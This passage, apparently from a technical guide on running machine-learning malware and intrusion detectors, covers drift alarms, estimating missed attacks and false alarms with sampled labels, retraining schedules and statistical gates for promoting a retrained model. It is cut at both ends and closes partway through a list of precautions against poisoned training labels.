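A team that tests each of 2,568 features every day at the 5% level will get about 128 false alarms a day, even if nothing has changed. Running the tests separately for each customer or file type multiplies that number.

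The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below about 0.00002, and the chance of any false alarm on a day without drift is at most 5%. The correction can miss moderate shifts, and a kernel test would need more than 50,000 random splits to produce such a small p-value.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with *k* × 0.05 / the number of tests. It then flags every feature up to the last one that meets its limit. With five tests and p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it flags three features, while Bonferroni would flag two. If the tests are independent, on average at most about 5% of the flagged features are false alarms.

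Neither correction helps with real but trivial changes, so an alarm should also require a minimum size of shift. Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin, in *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, note that a chance run of errors within a short window can set off a detector that monitors the error rate. They add separate monitors for malware and harmless files, and treat an overall alarm as false unless one of these monitors confirms it. Their monitors need labels, but a team without labels can use the same idea by raising an alarm only when both the scores and at least one important input have shifted.

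The best way to set the alarm limits is to run the planned monitors over six months of stored data and count the alarms. If the monitors would have gone off 200 times and the team has time to investigate one alarm a week, the limits are too tight. The team should also check that the monitors would have caught any known incidents in that period.

### Ruling out a broken data feed

Many sudden shifts come from faults in the tool's data pipeline. On a drift chart, the zero scores from Cloudflare's 2025 outage would look like a large change in traffic. A model retrained on such data would learn patterns caused by the fault.

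Several quick checks help to separate the two causes:

| Check | Suggests a fault | Suggests drift |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the change | Within minutes, often just after a release or configuration change | Over days or weeks |
| Location | One sensor, site or software version | Many sites running the same version |
| Values | More zeros, blanks or repeats of one value | Plausible values in new proportions |
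| Volume | Missing or duplicate items | The usual number |
| Fixed test items | Scores differ from the recorded ones | Scores match the recorded ones |

The first four checks can mislead, because an attack campaign can start within minutes at a single site and a new browser version can change web traffic everywhere overnight. The fixed test items are the clearest check. The team stores perhaps 100 files or requests with their correct features and scores, and sends them through the live system every hour. Since the items stay the same, any difference in a feature or score means something in the tool has changed.

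Matching scores rule out the feature code, the model and the configuration as causes of the drift, but not the sensors, because the test items usually enter the system after them. To check the sensors, the team can compare the number of items the detector received with an independent count, such as the mail server's total.

If the test items score as before, the counts agree and the shift lasts for several days, drift is the most likely explanation. The team should then find the segment where the shift is largest and have a sample of its items labelled to decide whether the alarm justifies a new model.

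## Measuring missed attacks and false alarms in production

To find out whether a live detector has become less accurate, a team needs verdicts on the items the detector scored. These verdicts come from analysts, users, outside threat intelligence and incident investigations. Each source covers only some of the items, and none covers a random sample.

### Where verdicts come from

Analysts mostly judge what the tool flagged, so their verdicts can show precision but not recall. A fall in confirmed attacks, like a fall in alert volume, may only mean that attackers launched fewer.

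The verdicts can also be wrong. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) includes an example report in which an alert was dismissed because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes", with no technical evidence given.

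One study of 12 people cannot establish a general error rate, but a team can measure its own. Suppose analysts close 700 alerts a week as false, and a second analyst rechecks a random 50 of them without seeing the first verdict. Each real attack found in that sample represents about 14 among the 700.

An automatic block does not confirm an attack either. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, analysed 14.4 million alerts from the supercomputing centre described earlier. A router there automatically blocked the addresses behind about 45% of the alerts. It was supposed to act only on high-confidence patterns, but almost two in five of the alerts from blocked addresses were benign triggers.

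Users report what gets in their way, such as a blocked program or spam in the inbox. They seldom notice malware that runs quietly, and some work around a mistaken block without reporting it. Attackers can also send false reports, such as by marking their own spam as wanted mail.

Threat intelligence is outside information about known malicious files, addresses and websites. A team can compare each day's new intelligence with its log of items the tool allowed, and every confirmed match is a missed attack. This can work quickly for widespread malware. According to *A Deep Dive into the VirusTotal File Feed*, malicious files appeared in VirusTotal's feed a median of 4.4 hours after they turned up on users' devices. But an attack built for one company may never reach such a feed, and vendors also miss phishing sites. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found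 that even the best vendors missed 30% of the phishing sites in its tests.

When several antivirus products agree, they may represent fewer independent opinions than there are products. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) studied 25 million scan reports covering a decade in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*. They found that some products' verdicts were strongly correlated and that these relationships changed quickly. Direct links between pairs of products, such as copying or licensing, explained less of the correlation than researchers had assumed. Leaving out known business partners therefore removes only part of the correlation.

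Incident investigations give the most reliable verdicts but also the fewest. The supercomputing centre recorded 227 successful attacks in two decades, but only 11 fell within the four years covered by its alert data. A detector that caught all 11 could still miss up to 24% of such attacks, at 95% confidence. Investigations also cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Zhang could not explain 3.4 million alerts, about 24% of the total. If one in 1,000 of these came from a real attack, that would be about 3,400 alerts, three times the 1,114 linked to confirmed attacks.

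### Sampling what the tool passed

The earlier detector scores 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. If its recall has fallen to 50%, the events it passes each day include 50 attacks. An analyst who checks 1,000 of those events at random has a 99.5% chance of finding no attacks, and would need to check about 600,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none in 1,000 checks is little evidence that the detector is working, because by the 3/*n* rule that result is compatible with up to 30,000 missed attacks a day.

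The team will learn more by looking where attacks are likelier. Say 40 of the 50 missed attacks are among the 10,000 passed events with the highest scores, just below the threshold. A random 1,000 of those events will contain about four attacks. Each event in the sample stands for ten, so the estimate is 40 missed attacks. With several groups, the team adds up the results:

estimated misses = the sum, over all groups, of attacks found × (items in the group / items checked)

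The tool caught 50 attacks, so estimated recall is 50 / (50 + 40), or 56%. This is too high because it leaves out the other ten missed attacks, which had low scores and lay outside the group. The estimate is also imprecise, because finding four attacks is consistent with a true number in the group anywhere from about 12 to 99, which puts recall between 34% and 81%. This range is too wide to tell 55% from 65%, but it does show that recall is no longer 99%.

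At 80 labels a day, checking 1,000 events takes two and a half working weeks. The team can spread the work over a month by sampling about 33 events each day from that day's 10,000 highest-scoring passed events. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from a single day's events, and it covers the whole month.

The model's score is a poor guide to attacks that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence, so the team should also sample other groups, such as events that a second detector flags, activity on machines with a recent incident, and programs that appear on only one computer. Each event must belong to exactly one group, and sampling within each group must be random.

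A small random sample of everything else is still useful for detecting missed attacks, but not for estimating how many there are. If the team checks 100 of the remaining 9.99 million events and finds one attack, the formula gives an estimate of about 100,000 missed attacks. That estimate is unreliable, but the attack needs immediate investigation.

Reviewing high-scoring passed items can also improve the model. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, simulated this with 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal from 2012 to 2014. A simulated expert labelled some of the highest-scoring files that no antivirus product had flagged, and they retrained their detector each week. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without reviews, 77% with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80. Choosing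 the files about which the model was least certain, a common alternative, did 17 percentage points worse.

The simulated expert was always right, because its labels came from later scans. When the researchers had it miss 10% of malware and mislabel 5% of harmless files as malware, detection fell from 89% to 82%. Their stream averaged only about 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews covered a far larger share than they would of 10 million events.

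### How long labels take to settle

Antivirus verdicts on new malware improve mainly in the first month. Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, followed 1,500 newly shared malware samples for 90 days. On the first day, an average of 64% of products detected each sample. The average rose to almost 69% by day 30 and then stayed flat. Ceschin and colleagues report that labels may take 20 to 30 days to settle. An earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 66% of malware was detected within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

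Scanners can take years to detect a malicious file. *Maat* (2020) describes a malicious Android app that the researchers had made from a harmless one. Every scanner on VirusTotal called it harmless for years, until one product flagged it in July 2019.

When a file's verdicts change, it usually gains detections. Among files scanned more than once in Miller and colleagues' data, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first and last scans, while 0.25% lost five or more. In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware, 91% of 44,383 malicious apps from 2013 later had more detections, and only 24 came to be counted as harmless.

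A team can accept a malicious verdict early but should wait before accepting a harmless one. Joyce and colleagues labelled the EMBER2024 dataset this way, calling a file malicious once five apparently unrelated antivirus products detected it, and harmless only if no product detected it in a new scan at least 30 days after its first submission.

A detection by a single antivirus product is not enough to label a file malicious. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 products scan 14,423 new Windows files every day for more than a year. Over half of all verdict changes were glitches that soon reversed. When one detection was enough to call a file malicious, the overall verdict changed at some point for 41.6% of files, compared with 3.1% when two were required. The researchers point out that a stable verdict can still be wrong.

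Training a detector on late labels can make it look far better than it was. When Miller and colleagues trained their detector only on labels available at the time, without any reviews, it caught 72% of malware. With labels collected months later, the same method caught 91%, because the model had learned from verdicts that nobody had yet. A team that replays past months to test a model needs to know what each label was on each date.

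The team can also adjust recent counts of missed attacks for labels that have not arrived yet. Suppose 72% of labels on missed attacks usually arrive within a week, and the team has found 18 missed attacks from a week ago. It should expect about 25 in total (18 / 0.72). The percentage has to come from the team's own records, because files that fooled its detector probably take longer to identify than ordinary malware. It makes sense to publish each month's recall 30 days after the month ends, with the date of the labels beside it, and to revise it after a year.

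### Planted tests

In a planted test, the team sends the live system an item whose true verdict they already know, so they don't have to wait for a label.

| Test | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor check, in which each sensor sends a marked event every few minutes | Data from that sensor still arrive | Whether the model scores them correctly |
| Harmless test file that antivirus makers have agreed to detect | The scanner is on and its alerts reach the team | Whether the learned model works, because a signature usually catches the file |
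| Replay of stored attacks | The current release bundle still catches those attacks | New attacks, and any sensor that the replay bypasses |
| Simulated attack, in which testers safely imitate an intruder on a real machine | The sensor, the model, the alert and the analyst's response all work for that technique | Other techniques, and machines with different settings |

A reasonable schedule is to run sensor checks continuously, the test file daily, replays weekly and after every release, and simulated attacks every few months. Replays of live malware need isolated machines.

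Testers can plant only attacks they know about, so the share of planted attacks that a tool catches is not its recall. A fall in that share still suggests that the tool or its data feed has changed, as a changed score does for the fixed test items described earlier.

Planted tests also need harmless items that resemble the attacks. Zhu and colleagues used two tools that disguise a program's code to make 120 new files from four known ransomware programs, and ran each file to confirm that it still did damage. They also made 80 files from two harmless programs with the same tools. Some antivirus products flagged the harmless files too, which suggests that they were reacting to the disguise. A team that had planted only the ransomware would have missed these false alarms and overrated those products.

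Someone has to mark planted items in the logs, or the team may count them as real attacks and later train on them. The analysts on duty should not know when a simulated attack will happen, but a named manager should, so that nobody shuts down a server because of a test.

### What security staff say about false alarms

Interviews with security staff show that they use the term "false positive" loosely. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 people, who complained about the volume of alerts but not about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 20 more to find out why. Most of the alerts that staff called false positives were benign triggers.

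Wrong detections and benign triggers need different fixes. Retraining may help with a wrong detection, such as mistaking an installer for malware. For a benign trigger, such as a correct report that an administrator used a remote-control program, the team needs a list of approved uses. Analysts should therefore have at least five options when they close an alert: real attack, failed attack, benign trigger, wrong detection and undecided.

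Agreeing on a definition in advance does not always prevent false positives. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes a detector built to match a definition supplied by security experts. The experts judged most of its alerts to be false positives, even though the alerts fitted their definition. The paper recommends checking first whether the attack resembles activity that the organisation expects. It also cites a survey in which organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alerts, the work of about ten full-time employees.

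Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The practitioners valued machine learning for catching subtle attacks but saw false positives as its overwhelming drawback, so they wanted to use it alongside written rules. Few mentioned resistance to deliberate evasion as a reason to choose a tool.

The practitioners also found it hard to decide how long to keep old data, which affects how well a team can track drift. The label studies suggest keeping records of items the tool let through for at least a year, so that a team can check them against threat intelligence that arrives late. Each interview study had at most 20 participants, so the interviews show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are.

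Tired analysts may ask for exceptions that silence a noisy alert. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. Each one reduces the false alarm count but also hides any attack that matches it. The team should give every exception an expiry date and sample the events it silences as another group.

### One page of measures

A short page that people read every week is more useful than a large dashboard. These limits suit the running example, in which five analysts can handle 200 alerts a day.

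| Measure | Owner | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts without a verdict after 24 hours | Shift lead | Over 5% of the day's alerts |
| Wrong detections and benign triggers, as separate counts | Detection engineer | Together over 100 a day, averaged over a week |
| Real attacks among 50 closed alerts that a second analyst checks each week | Head of security operations | Any |
| Attacks among 1,000 high-scoring passed events each month | Data scientist | Two or more |
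| Passed items that later intelligence shows to be malicious | Threat-intelligence analyst | Any that ran on a company machine |
| Replayed attacks that the tool catches | Detection engineer | Any miss that it caught last time |
| Sensors sending data | IT operations | Over 2% fewer than at the same hour last week, or any critical server silent for 15 minutes |

The limit of two attacks in the monthly sample comes from the Poisson formula. If four in five missed attacks have scores that fall in the sampled group, the alarm goes off in about 0.3% of months when recall is 99%, 48% when recall is 80%, and 91% when recall is 50%. A team that needs to notice a fall to 80% within a month has to check more events or find a group where missed attacks are more concentrated.

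## Scheduling re-tests and deciding whether a retrained model replaces the old one

A re-test checks whether the incumbent still meets its acceptance criteria on recent data. If it does not, the team usually trains a challenger on newer data and then decides whether to promote it, meaning to let it replace the incumbent. A drift alarm can be a good reason to re-test, but it is not evidence that a particular challenger is better.

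### When to re-test

A team can re-test on fixed dates, after a drift alarm, or after an event that is likely to affect the detector. Fixed dates should be the basis of the schedule, because drift statistics barely shift when attackers change their methods. With fixed dates, the team also knows in advance when it will need analysts to label items.

How often to retrain depends on two costs. Let *C* be the cost of one round of retraining, including labels, tests and rollout. Let *g* be the amount by which the monthly loss from errors grows for each month that the model ages. If the team retrains every *T* months, the average monthly cost is:

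*C* / *T* + *g* × *T* / 2

The average monthly cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*C* / *g*). Suppose a round costs $12,000 and the monthly loss grows by $6,000 a month. The best interval is two months, at an average cost of $12,000 a month. Retraining every month, or only every four months, would cost $15,000 a month. Because an interval that is wrong by a factor of two adds only 25%, a rough estimate of *g* is good enough. The formula assumes that models get worse at a steady pace, but some fail suddenly, so the team needs triggers as well as scheduled dates.

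**Drift alarms.** In the two studies of Android malware families described earlier, retraining only after an alarm was nearly as accurate as constant retraining. Mishra and Stamp trained 49% fewer models for the Boxer family (35 instead of 69), but only 31% fewer for Malap, which set off the alarm more often. Whether the models were retrained mattered much more than exactly when. When Berruz Chungata and colleagues retrained on every batch, the weakest of their four types of classifier reached 93.3% accuracy, while the strongest reached only 84.2% without retraining.

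Both studies made retraining easier than it is in practice. Each batch held 50 apps, and the researchers trained on the first 25 or 30 and tested on the rest. The model was therefore trained on correctly labeled apps almost as new as the ones it was tested on. A company whose labels take 30 days to become final would be retraining on month-old attacks.

Drift alarms are also an unreliable way to decide when to re-test. Tripathi and colleagues ran three standard drift detectors on the same stream of Android apps, and each raised its first alarm at a different time. False alarms generally became more common as the share of harmless apps rose, which is a concern for a tool that processes 100,000 harmless events for every attack.

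Retraining before errors piled up gave better accuracy. A second model learns which malware the main model recognises and raises an alarm when new malware stops resembling that group. If the main model's average confidence has also fallen, the new malware is probably starting to look harmless to it, and it is time to retrain. In a timing test on AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps, this kind of alarm led to 19 retrainings instead of five and took almost nine times as much computing time. The second model also needs labels, so delays in labelling limit how early it can raise an alarm.

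**Events.** Some changes justify a re-test before any statistic moves:

| Event | Why old test results may no longer hold | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| A new platform, such as a new version of Windows | Its harmless programs differ from those in the training data | False alarms on at least 3,000 programs from that platform |
| A new attack family | The model has no examples of it | Recall on every confirmed sample |
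| A changed data feed, such as a new log format | Features may have changed their meaning | The fixed test items, then feature values before and after the change |
| A wave of AI-assisted attacks | Attackers can send more attacks and more variants of each | Altered attacks, and the number of alerts that analysts can handle |

New malware families need their own re-test trigger because overall recall can stay high while a model misses much of the malware from them. In *Trident*, an ordinary decision-tree model missed 50% of the malware from new families in the first test month but under 4% of the malware from families in its training data. New families made up only 3% of that month's malware, but 23% nine months later.

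AI-assisted attacks are a current example. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to the trade publication CyberScoop. It described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. A detector may therefore still recognise them, but the extra real alerts would take up analysts' time. In the running example, five analysts can handle 200 alerts a day. If daily attacks rose from 100 to 180, a detector with 99% recall would raise 178 real alerts, leaving room for 22 false ones instead of 101. The team would have to cut the false-positive rate by almost four-fifths or find more analysts.

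This example calendar suits a company that runs its own detector, can label 80 items a day and has decided to retrain every two months.

| When | Work |
|---|---|
| Every week | Replay stored attacks and review drift alarms |
| First week of every month | Re-test the incumbent on the latest month whose labels have had 30 days to settle |
| January, March, May and so on | Train a challenger in week one, run it in shadow in weeks two and three, and decide on promotion in week four |
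| Every quarter | Run the full acceptance test, including altered attacks and separate results for each group |
| Every January | Re-score the past year with settled labels, renew the test sets and estimate the retraining interval again |
| Within two working days of an event | Run the matching test from the table above |

At 80 labels a day, the team can label about 1,680 items a month. The monthly search for missed attacks takes 1,000 of those, and the weekly second looks at closed alerts take about 200 in total. That leaves fewer than 500 labels a month for retraining and comparing models, so the team has to choose carefully which items to label.

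### Choosing which items to label

Active learning makes the most of a small number of labels. A program picks the unlabelled items that would probably improve the model most, analysts label only those, and the team retrains the model with them. *SAGE* (2025) lists the common ways of picking. The program can choose the items the model is least confident about, or those that several models disagree on. It can also favour uncertain items that resemble many others, or choose a batch that covers the whole range of the data.

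*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) is a well-known example of monthly retraining. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) uses it as a case study and describes the process. Each month, analysts label a selection of new apps. The researchers add those apps to the training data, retrain the model from its current state instead of from scratch, and test it on the next month's apps.

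The model's encoder places apps from the same malware family close together, much as CADE's autoencoder does, and its classifier uses the encoder's output to reach a verdict. To pick apps for labelling, the program assumes that the model's verdict on each app is correct and measures how badly the app then fits among similar training apps. Analysts label the apps that fit worst. This method did better than all the earlier methods in the comparison.

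Retraining can work with fairly few labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) used Android and Windows data to test several ways of choosing which files to label, with labels for about 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of incoming files. At 10%, most of these methods closely matched a detector that had labels for every file. The *Trident* study retrained its decision-tree model every month with labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, or roughly 70 files. Average recall rose from 93.6% to 95.8%, and the false-positive rate fell slightly. Earlier research cited in *Trident* found that random selection did about as well as more complex methods on that dataset.

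Those percentages do not carry over to a busy network, where 10% of 10 million daily events would be a million labels. Random picking worked in the *Trident* study because more than half of the files were malware, but 70 random events from the running example would almost certainly contain no attack. The method of picking matters more when attacks are rarer. A sensible first choice is to review the highest-scoring items that the tool let through, which worked better than picking by uncertainty in the simulation by Miller and colleagues.

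More labels for new apps do not seem to make up for missing labels on older ones. *SEED* compares detectors at budgets of 50 to 250 new labels a month. On one Android dataset, labeling only part of the older data consistently reduced detection of malware from those earlier periods, whatever the monthly budget.

Items that the program chose for being difficult are unsuitable for measuring accuracy. A model that gets 70% of them right may be right on 99.9% of ordinary traffic. The team should keep a separate random sample for comparing models and never train on it.

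### An alarm does not justify promotion

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested what happens when a team promotes a new model after every alarm. From each of three public benchmarks of network traffic (CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT), they built streams of 100 windows, with 128 connections in each window, half of them attacks. In the runs with drift, the mix moved from old traffic to new over the first 80 windows. In the runs without drift, they proposed new models at random times, much as false alarms would. They repeated each setting 30 times with different random numbers and tested every policy on the same traffic within each repetition.

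The original model trained on 2,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious connections, and each challenger trained on either 512 or 2,000 of each. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless connections the model lets through. The table shows the difference in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, between promoting every challenger and keeping the original model throughout.

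| Setting | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift, 512 per class | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| No drift, 2,000 per class | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Drift, 512 per class, incumbent's preprocessing | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| Drift, 512 per class, own preprocessing | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| Drift, 512 per class, stricter data split | +6.57 | +2.23 | +0.68 |
| Drift, 2,000 per class, stricter data split | +7.10 | +3.90 | +1.06 |

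Each pair of rows comes from its own set of runs, so only comparisons within a pair are exact. The stricter split, described earlier, keeps identical feature lists on the same side.

Without drift, promotion replaced a healthy model with one trained on a quarter as much data, and accuracy fell. When the challenger had as much data as the incumbent, the average loss disappeared. The other cause of harm was reusing the incumbent's preprocessing. In the third row, each challenger had to use scaling fitted to the incumbent's old training data, which turned an average gain of about one point on ToN-IoT into a loss of almost five. The median stream lost 2.4 points, but seven of the 30 lost more than ten. A challenger should therefore come with its own preprocessing, as part of a complete release bundle.

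More training data helped under drift mainly by reducing false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, the false-positive rate fell from 31.2% to 27.5% while recall stayed about the same. Both false-positive rates are far too high for live use, so the experiment compares promotion policies but does not show how well a good detector would perform. Most of these results come from a single type of classifier, and the harm under drift did not appear with more robust ones.

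The researchers also tried a gate that promotes a challenger only if it does at least as well as the incumbent on 32 freshly labelled connections, half of them attacks. In the CICIDS2017 runs without drift, the gate reduced the average loss of the 512-per-class challengers from 1.70 points to 0.73. A stricter version, which also rejected ties, reduced it to 0.03. When the challengers had as much training data as the incumbent, neither gate produced a measurable gain, and the stricter one slightly reduced accuracy on UNSW-NB15.

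The gate takes less than half a day, whereas increasing the training set from 512 to 2,000 examples per class takes 2,976 more labels for each challenger, or 37 working days at 80 labels a day. The gate is worth using when a team is short of labelled data, but on average it adds little when the team has enough for a full-sized challenger.

The 16 attacks are harder to find than you would expect from those figures. When only 1% of connections were attacks, about two-thirds of random 32-item samples contained none, and the gate no longer prevented harm. At the running example's rate of one in 100,000, the team has to take recent attacks from incidents, threat intelligence and its reviews of high-scoring items instead of from random samples.

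In 13 replays of benchmark traffic in the order it was recorded, promoting every challenger always did at least as well as keeping the original model, and often did far better because the original model's accuracy had dropped sharply. One model trained on Wednesday's traffic had a balanced accuracy of 51.8% on Friday's, barely better than guessing. Promoting every challenger added 35.3 points, and the 32-label gate added 27.6. The most cautious rule, which required strong statistical evidence before each promotion, added only 0.9.

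On two UNSW-NB15 timelines where the original model was still at 83% to 84%, the stricter gate added 11.1 and 9.0 points, slightly more than the 8.4 and 7.6 from promoting every retrained model. Thirteen replays cannot show how often promotion does harm in live networks, but they suggest that the losses in the table require unusual conditions.

The size of the drift did not help to separate good promotions from bad ones. Across 250 alarms, the researchers found practically no correlation (between −0.01 and +0.05) between the drift score and the accuracy gained or lost over the next five windows. The current model's recent accuracy was a much better guide, since gains tended to be larger when it was lower (correlations of about −0.7). Part of this relation is automatic, because a failing model leaves more room for improvement, but the team should still start by checking how well the current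 model is doing after an alarm.

### Comparing two models on the same items

A gate that checks only which model scored higher on 32 items can easily pass a worse model by luck. In the runs with borrowed preprocessing, 23% of the challengers that passed the basic gate did worse than the incumbent afterwards. A paired test reduces this risk. The team runs both models on the same items and counts wins, which only the challenger got right, and losses, which only the incumbent got right.

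If the two models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to be a win as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of getting at least the observed number of wins by chance. With *w* wins among *n* such items:

*p* = (number of ways to get *w* or more heads in *n* tosses) / 2^*n*

Suppose the challenger has six wins and one loss. Seven tosses of a fair coin can give six heads in seven ways and seven heads in one way, so *p* = 8 / 128, or 0.06. With seven wins and one loss, *p* = 9 / 256, or 0.035. Under the usual 5% limit, the team would promote the challenger only in the second case. With no losses, five wins are enough.

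The test often misses real improvements when the sample is small. A challenger that wins on 12% of items and loses on 2% is ten percentage points better, but it passes only about 21% of the time with 32 items, compared with about 83% with 100.

As in the shadow run, analysts only need to label the items on which the two models disagree, here about 14 of the 100.

The test counts every item equally, which is wrong for most security tools. A challenger that avoids seven of the old model's false alarms but misses one ransomware file the old model caught would pass, and few teams would accept that trade. A better approach is to compare the models separately on attacks and on harmless items, and to require that the challenger is not clearly worse on either.

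The improvement also has to be worth the cost of rollout. If a rollout costs $3,000 in staff time and an average error costs $10, the challenger must make at least 300 fewer errors than the current model would before the next replacement. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues point out that this calculation should exclude the cost of training the challenger, because that money is already spent whether or not the challenger is deployed.

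The evidence required to promote a challenger should depend on how well the incumbent is performing. If the incumbent still meets its acceptance criteria, the team can wait for a *p* below 0.05. If it is failing badly, waiting for that much evidence could do far more harm than promoting a mediocre model, so the team should promote any challenger that is ahead on the labelled items and meets the critical-items and false-positive limits, and watch it closely during the staged rollout.

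### New mistakes in a better model

A challenger can be more accurate overall and still get some items wrong that the incumbent got right. The usual name for this is bad churn:

bad churn = items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong / all test items

Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, a post from the security company FireEye, measured how retraining changed a model's errors on Windows files from 2017. Krisiloff trained the original model on files from January to August, tested it on files from September and October, then added the files it got wrong to the training data and retrained. On files from November and December, the retrained model was more accurate than the original (99.33% against 99.10%), but it made 246 errors that the original had not.

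The test set held roughly 200,000 files, so the new model must also have corrected about 700 old errors. A paired test would strongly favour it. But if some of the 246 files belong to a customer's payroll program, or to malware the customer thought was under control, that customer will see the update as a step backwards. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) calls this security regression and warns that malware the old model caught can slip past the new one.

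Krisiloff tried two ways to reduce the new errors:

| Model | Accuracy | Bad churn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.10% | – |
| Ordinary retraining | 99.33% | 0.12% |
| Original model kept, with 100 decision trees added | 99.34% | 0.05% |
| Retraining with less weight on files that the original got wrong | 99.38% | 0.09% |

Adding trees keeps most of the old model's behaviour, but it works only if the features stay the same. Giving less weight to samples the old model got wrong also works with new features. Krisiloff expected both methods to reduce accuracy somewhat and was surprised that they didn't. Many of the "mistakes" may have been wrong labels, in which case giving them less weight reduced noise.

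Retraining can also disrupt rules that use the model's score. Krisiloff gives the example of a system that alerts on any web address scoring above 0.9, and on any blocklisted address scoring above 0.5. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the second rule catches many more of them. The team has to choose the threshold again for every challenger and test the rules that depend on it.

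A promotion rule should therefore limit bad churn as well as total errors. A reasonable rule allows no new errors on critical items or on replayed attacks that the incumbent catches. For everything else, an analyst reviews the newly missed attacks and newly flagged programs, starting with those found on the most machines. If a challenger is much better overall but misses a few known attacks that the incumbent catches, analysts can often write signatures for those attacks and still promote the challenger.

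**Forgetting old attacks.** Bad churn grows when a team retrains only on recent data. *MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers could exploit this by sending out old malware again, perhaps slightly modified, after the model has forgotten it. The danger increases with each update unless the team preserves the older knowledge. Old malware may also return without any such plan. Mishra and Stamp noticed that the accuracy of their never-retrained models sometimes recovered, and they suspect that old variants had come back into use.

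The usual protection is replay, which here means keeping some old items in the training data, but it can slow adaptation. In tests by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, challengers trained on half old and half new traffic did clearly worse on one of the three benchmarks than challengers trained on new traffic alone, even with the stricter data split. Their streams contained no old traffic after window 80, so remembering it could hardly improve the results. A live network has no such cut-off, so it makes sense to keep examples of every major attack family in the training set and check them with the weekly replays.

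**Resistance to altered attacks.** *More Is Never Less* (2026) notes that a detector's robustness may change with every monthly retraining, so a result from the first release soon goes out of date. Its monthly tests, like the evasion test described earlier, start only from malware that the current model catches. Malware that the model already misses counts towards recall instead. Including it in the evasion test could make a model that catches very little look hard to evade, or could count every miss as a successful disguise.

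### Labels that come from the tool or from attackers

Labelling is slow, so teams are tempted to retrain on the old model's most confident verdicts, treating them as labels. This is called pseudo-labelling or self-training. Alam and colleagues explain that it is risky under drift because more of the confident verdicts are wrong as the data move away from the training data, and each round of retraining reinforces the errors. Researchers call this self-poisoning.

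Suppose the model labels 1,000 new files harmless with high confidence, but 40 of them belong to a new malware family. Retraining on those labels gives the model 40 examples of the family marked as harmless. Next month it will be more confident that the family is harmless, and a confidence-based check will be less likely to send such files to an analyst. DroidEvolver, the Android detector mentioned earlier, updates itself this way, and it did worse than first reported once other researchers corrected for biases in the data. A similar method called MORPH produced many false positives.

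Self-training has improved since then. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) describes a method for Windows malware that needs no new human labels. It turns programs into images, trains on old labelled files and new unlabelled ones together, and discards the labels it assigns to new files when they look unreliable. It matched leading methods that had true labels for 300 of the new files. But a team that can label 80 items a day could produce 300 labels in less than four days. Such a team would do better to label the files, because it would then know which verdicts are right. Self-training makes more sense for a small organisation with no analysts to spare, provided it tests every challenger on a few human-labelled items.

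Self-training also happens by accident. A tool may block a file and log the block in a database that an engineer uses a year later as a list of known malware. An alert that closes automatically after 30 days can likewise end up labeled "harmless". Each label should therefore include its source, and the training program should leave out any that trace back only to the tool.

**Poisoned training data.** Attackers can also supply wrong labels on purpose. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes the simplest method, label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on training items but not the items themselves. The false spam reports described earlier work this way. Systems that learn continuously are more exposed than those that train once, because they store old examples and reuse them at every update,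 so a single corrupted batch can affect every later model.

The promotion test only partly protects against poisoned data. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues assumed throughout that nobody had tampered with the data, and they do not present their gates as a defence against poisoning. In one early check, they flipped up to 40% of the 32 labels at random, and the gate still avoided harm. A real attacker would instead target the labels for one kind of attack, and a challenger that misses that kind could still win a general comparison.

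Several precautions make poisoning harder:

- Limit the share of training labels that can come from any one customer, account or outside feed.
- Keep the comparison set out of reach of user reports, with labels only from the team's own analysts.
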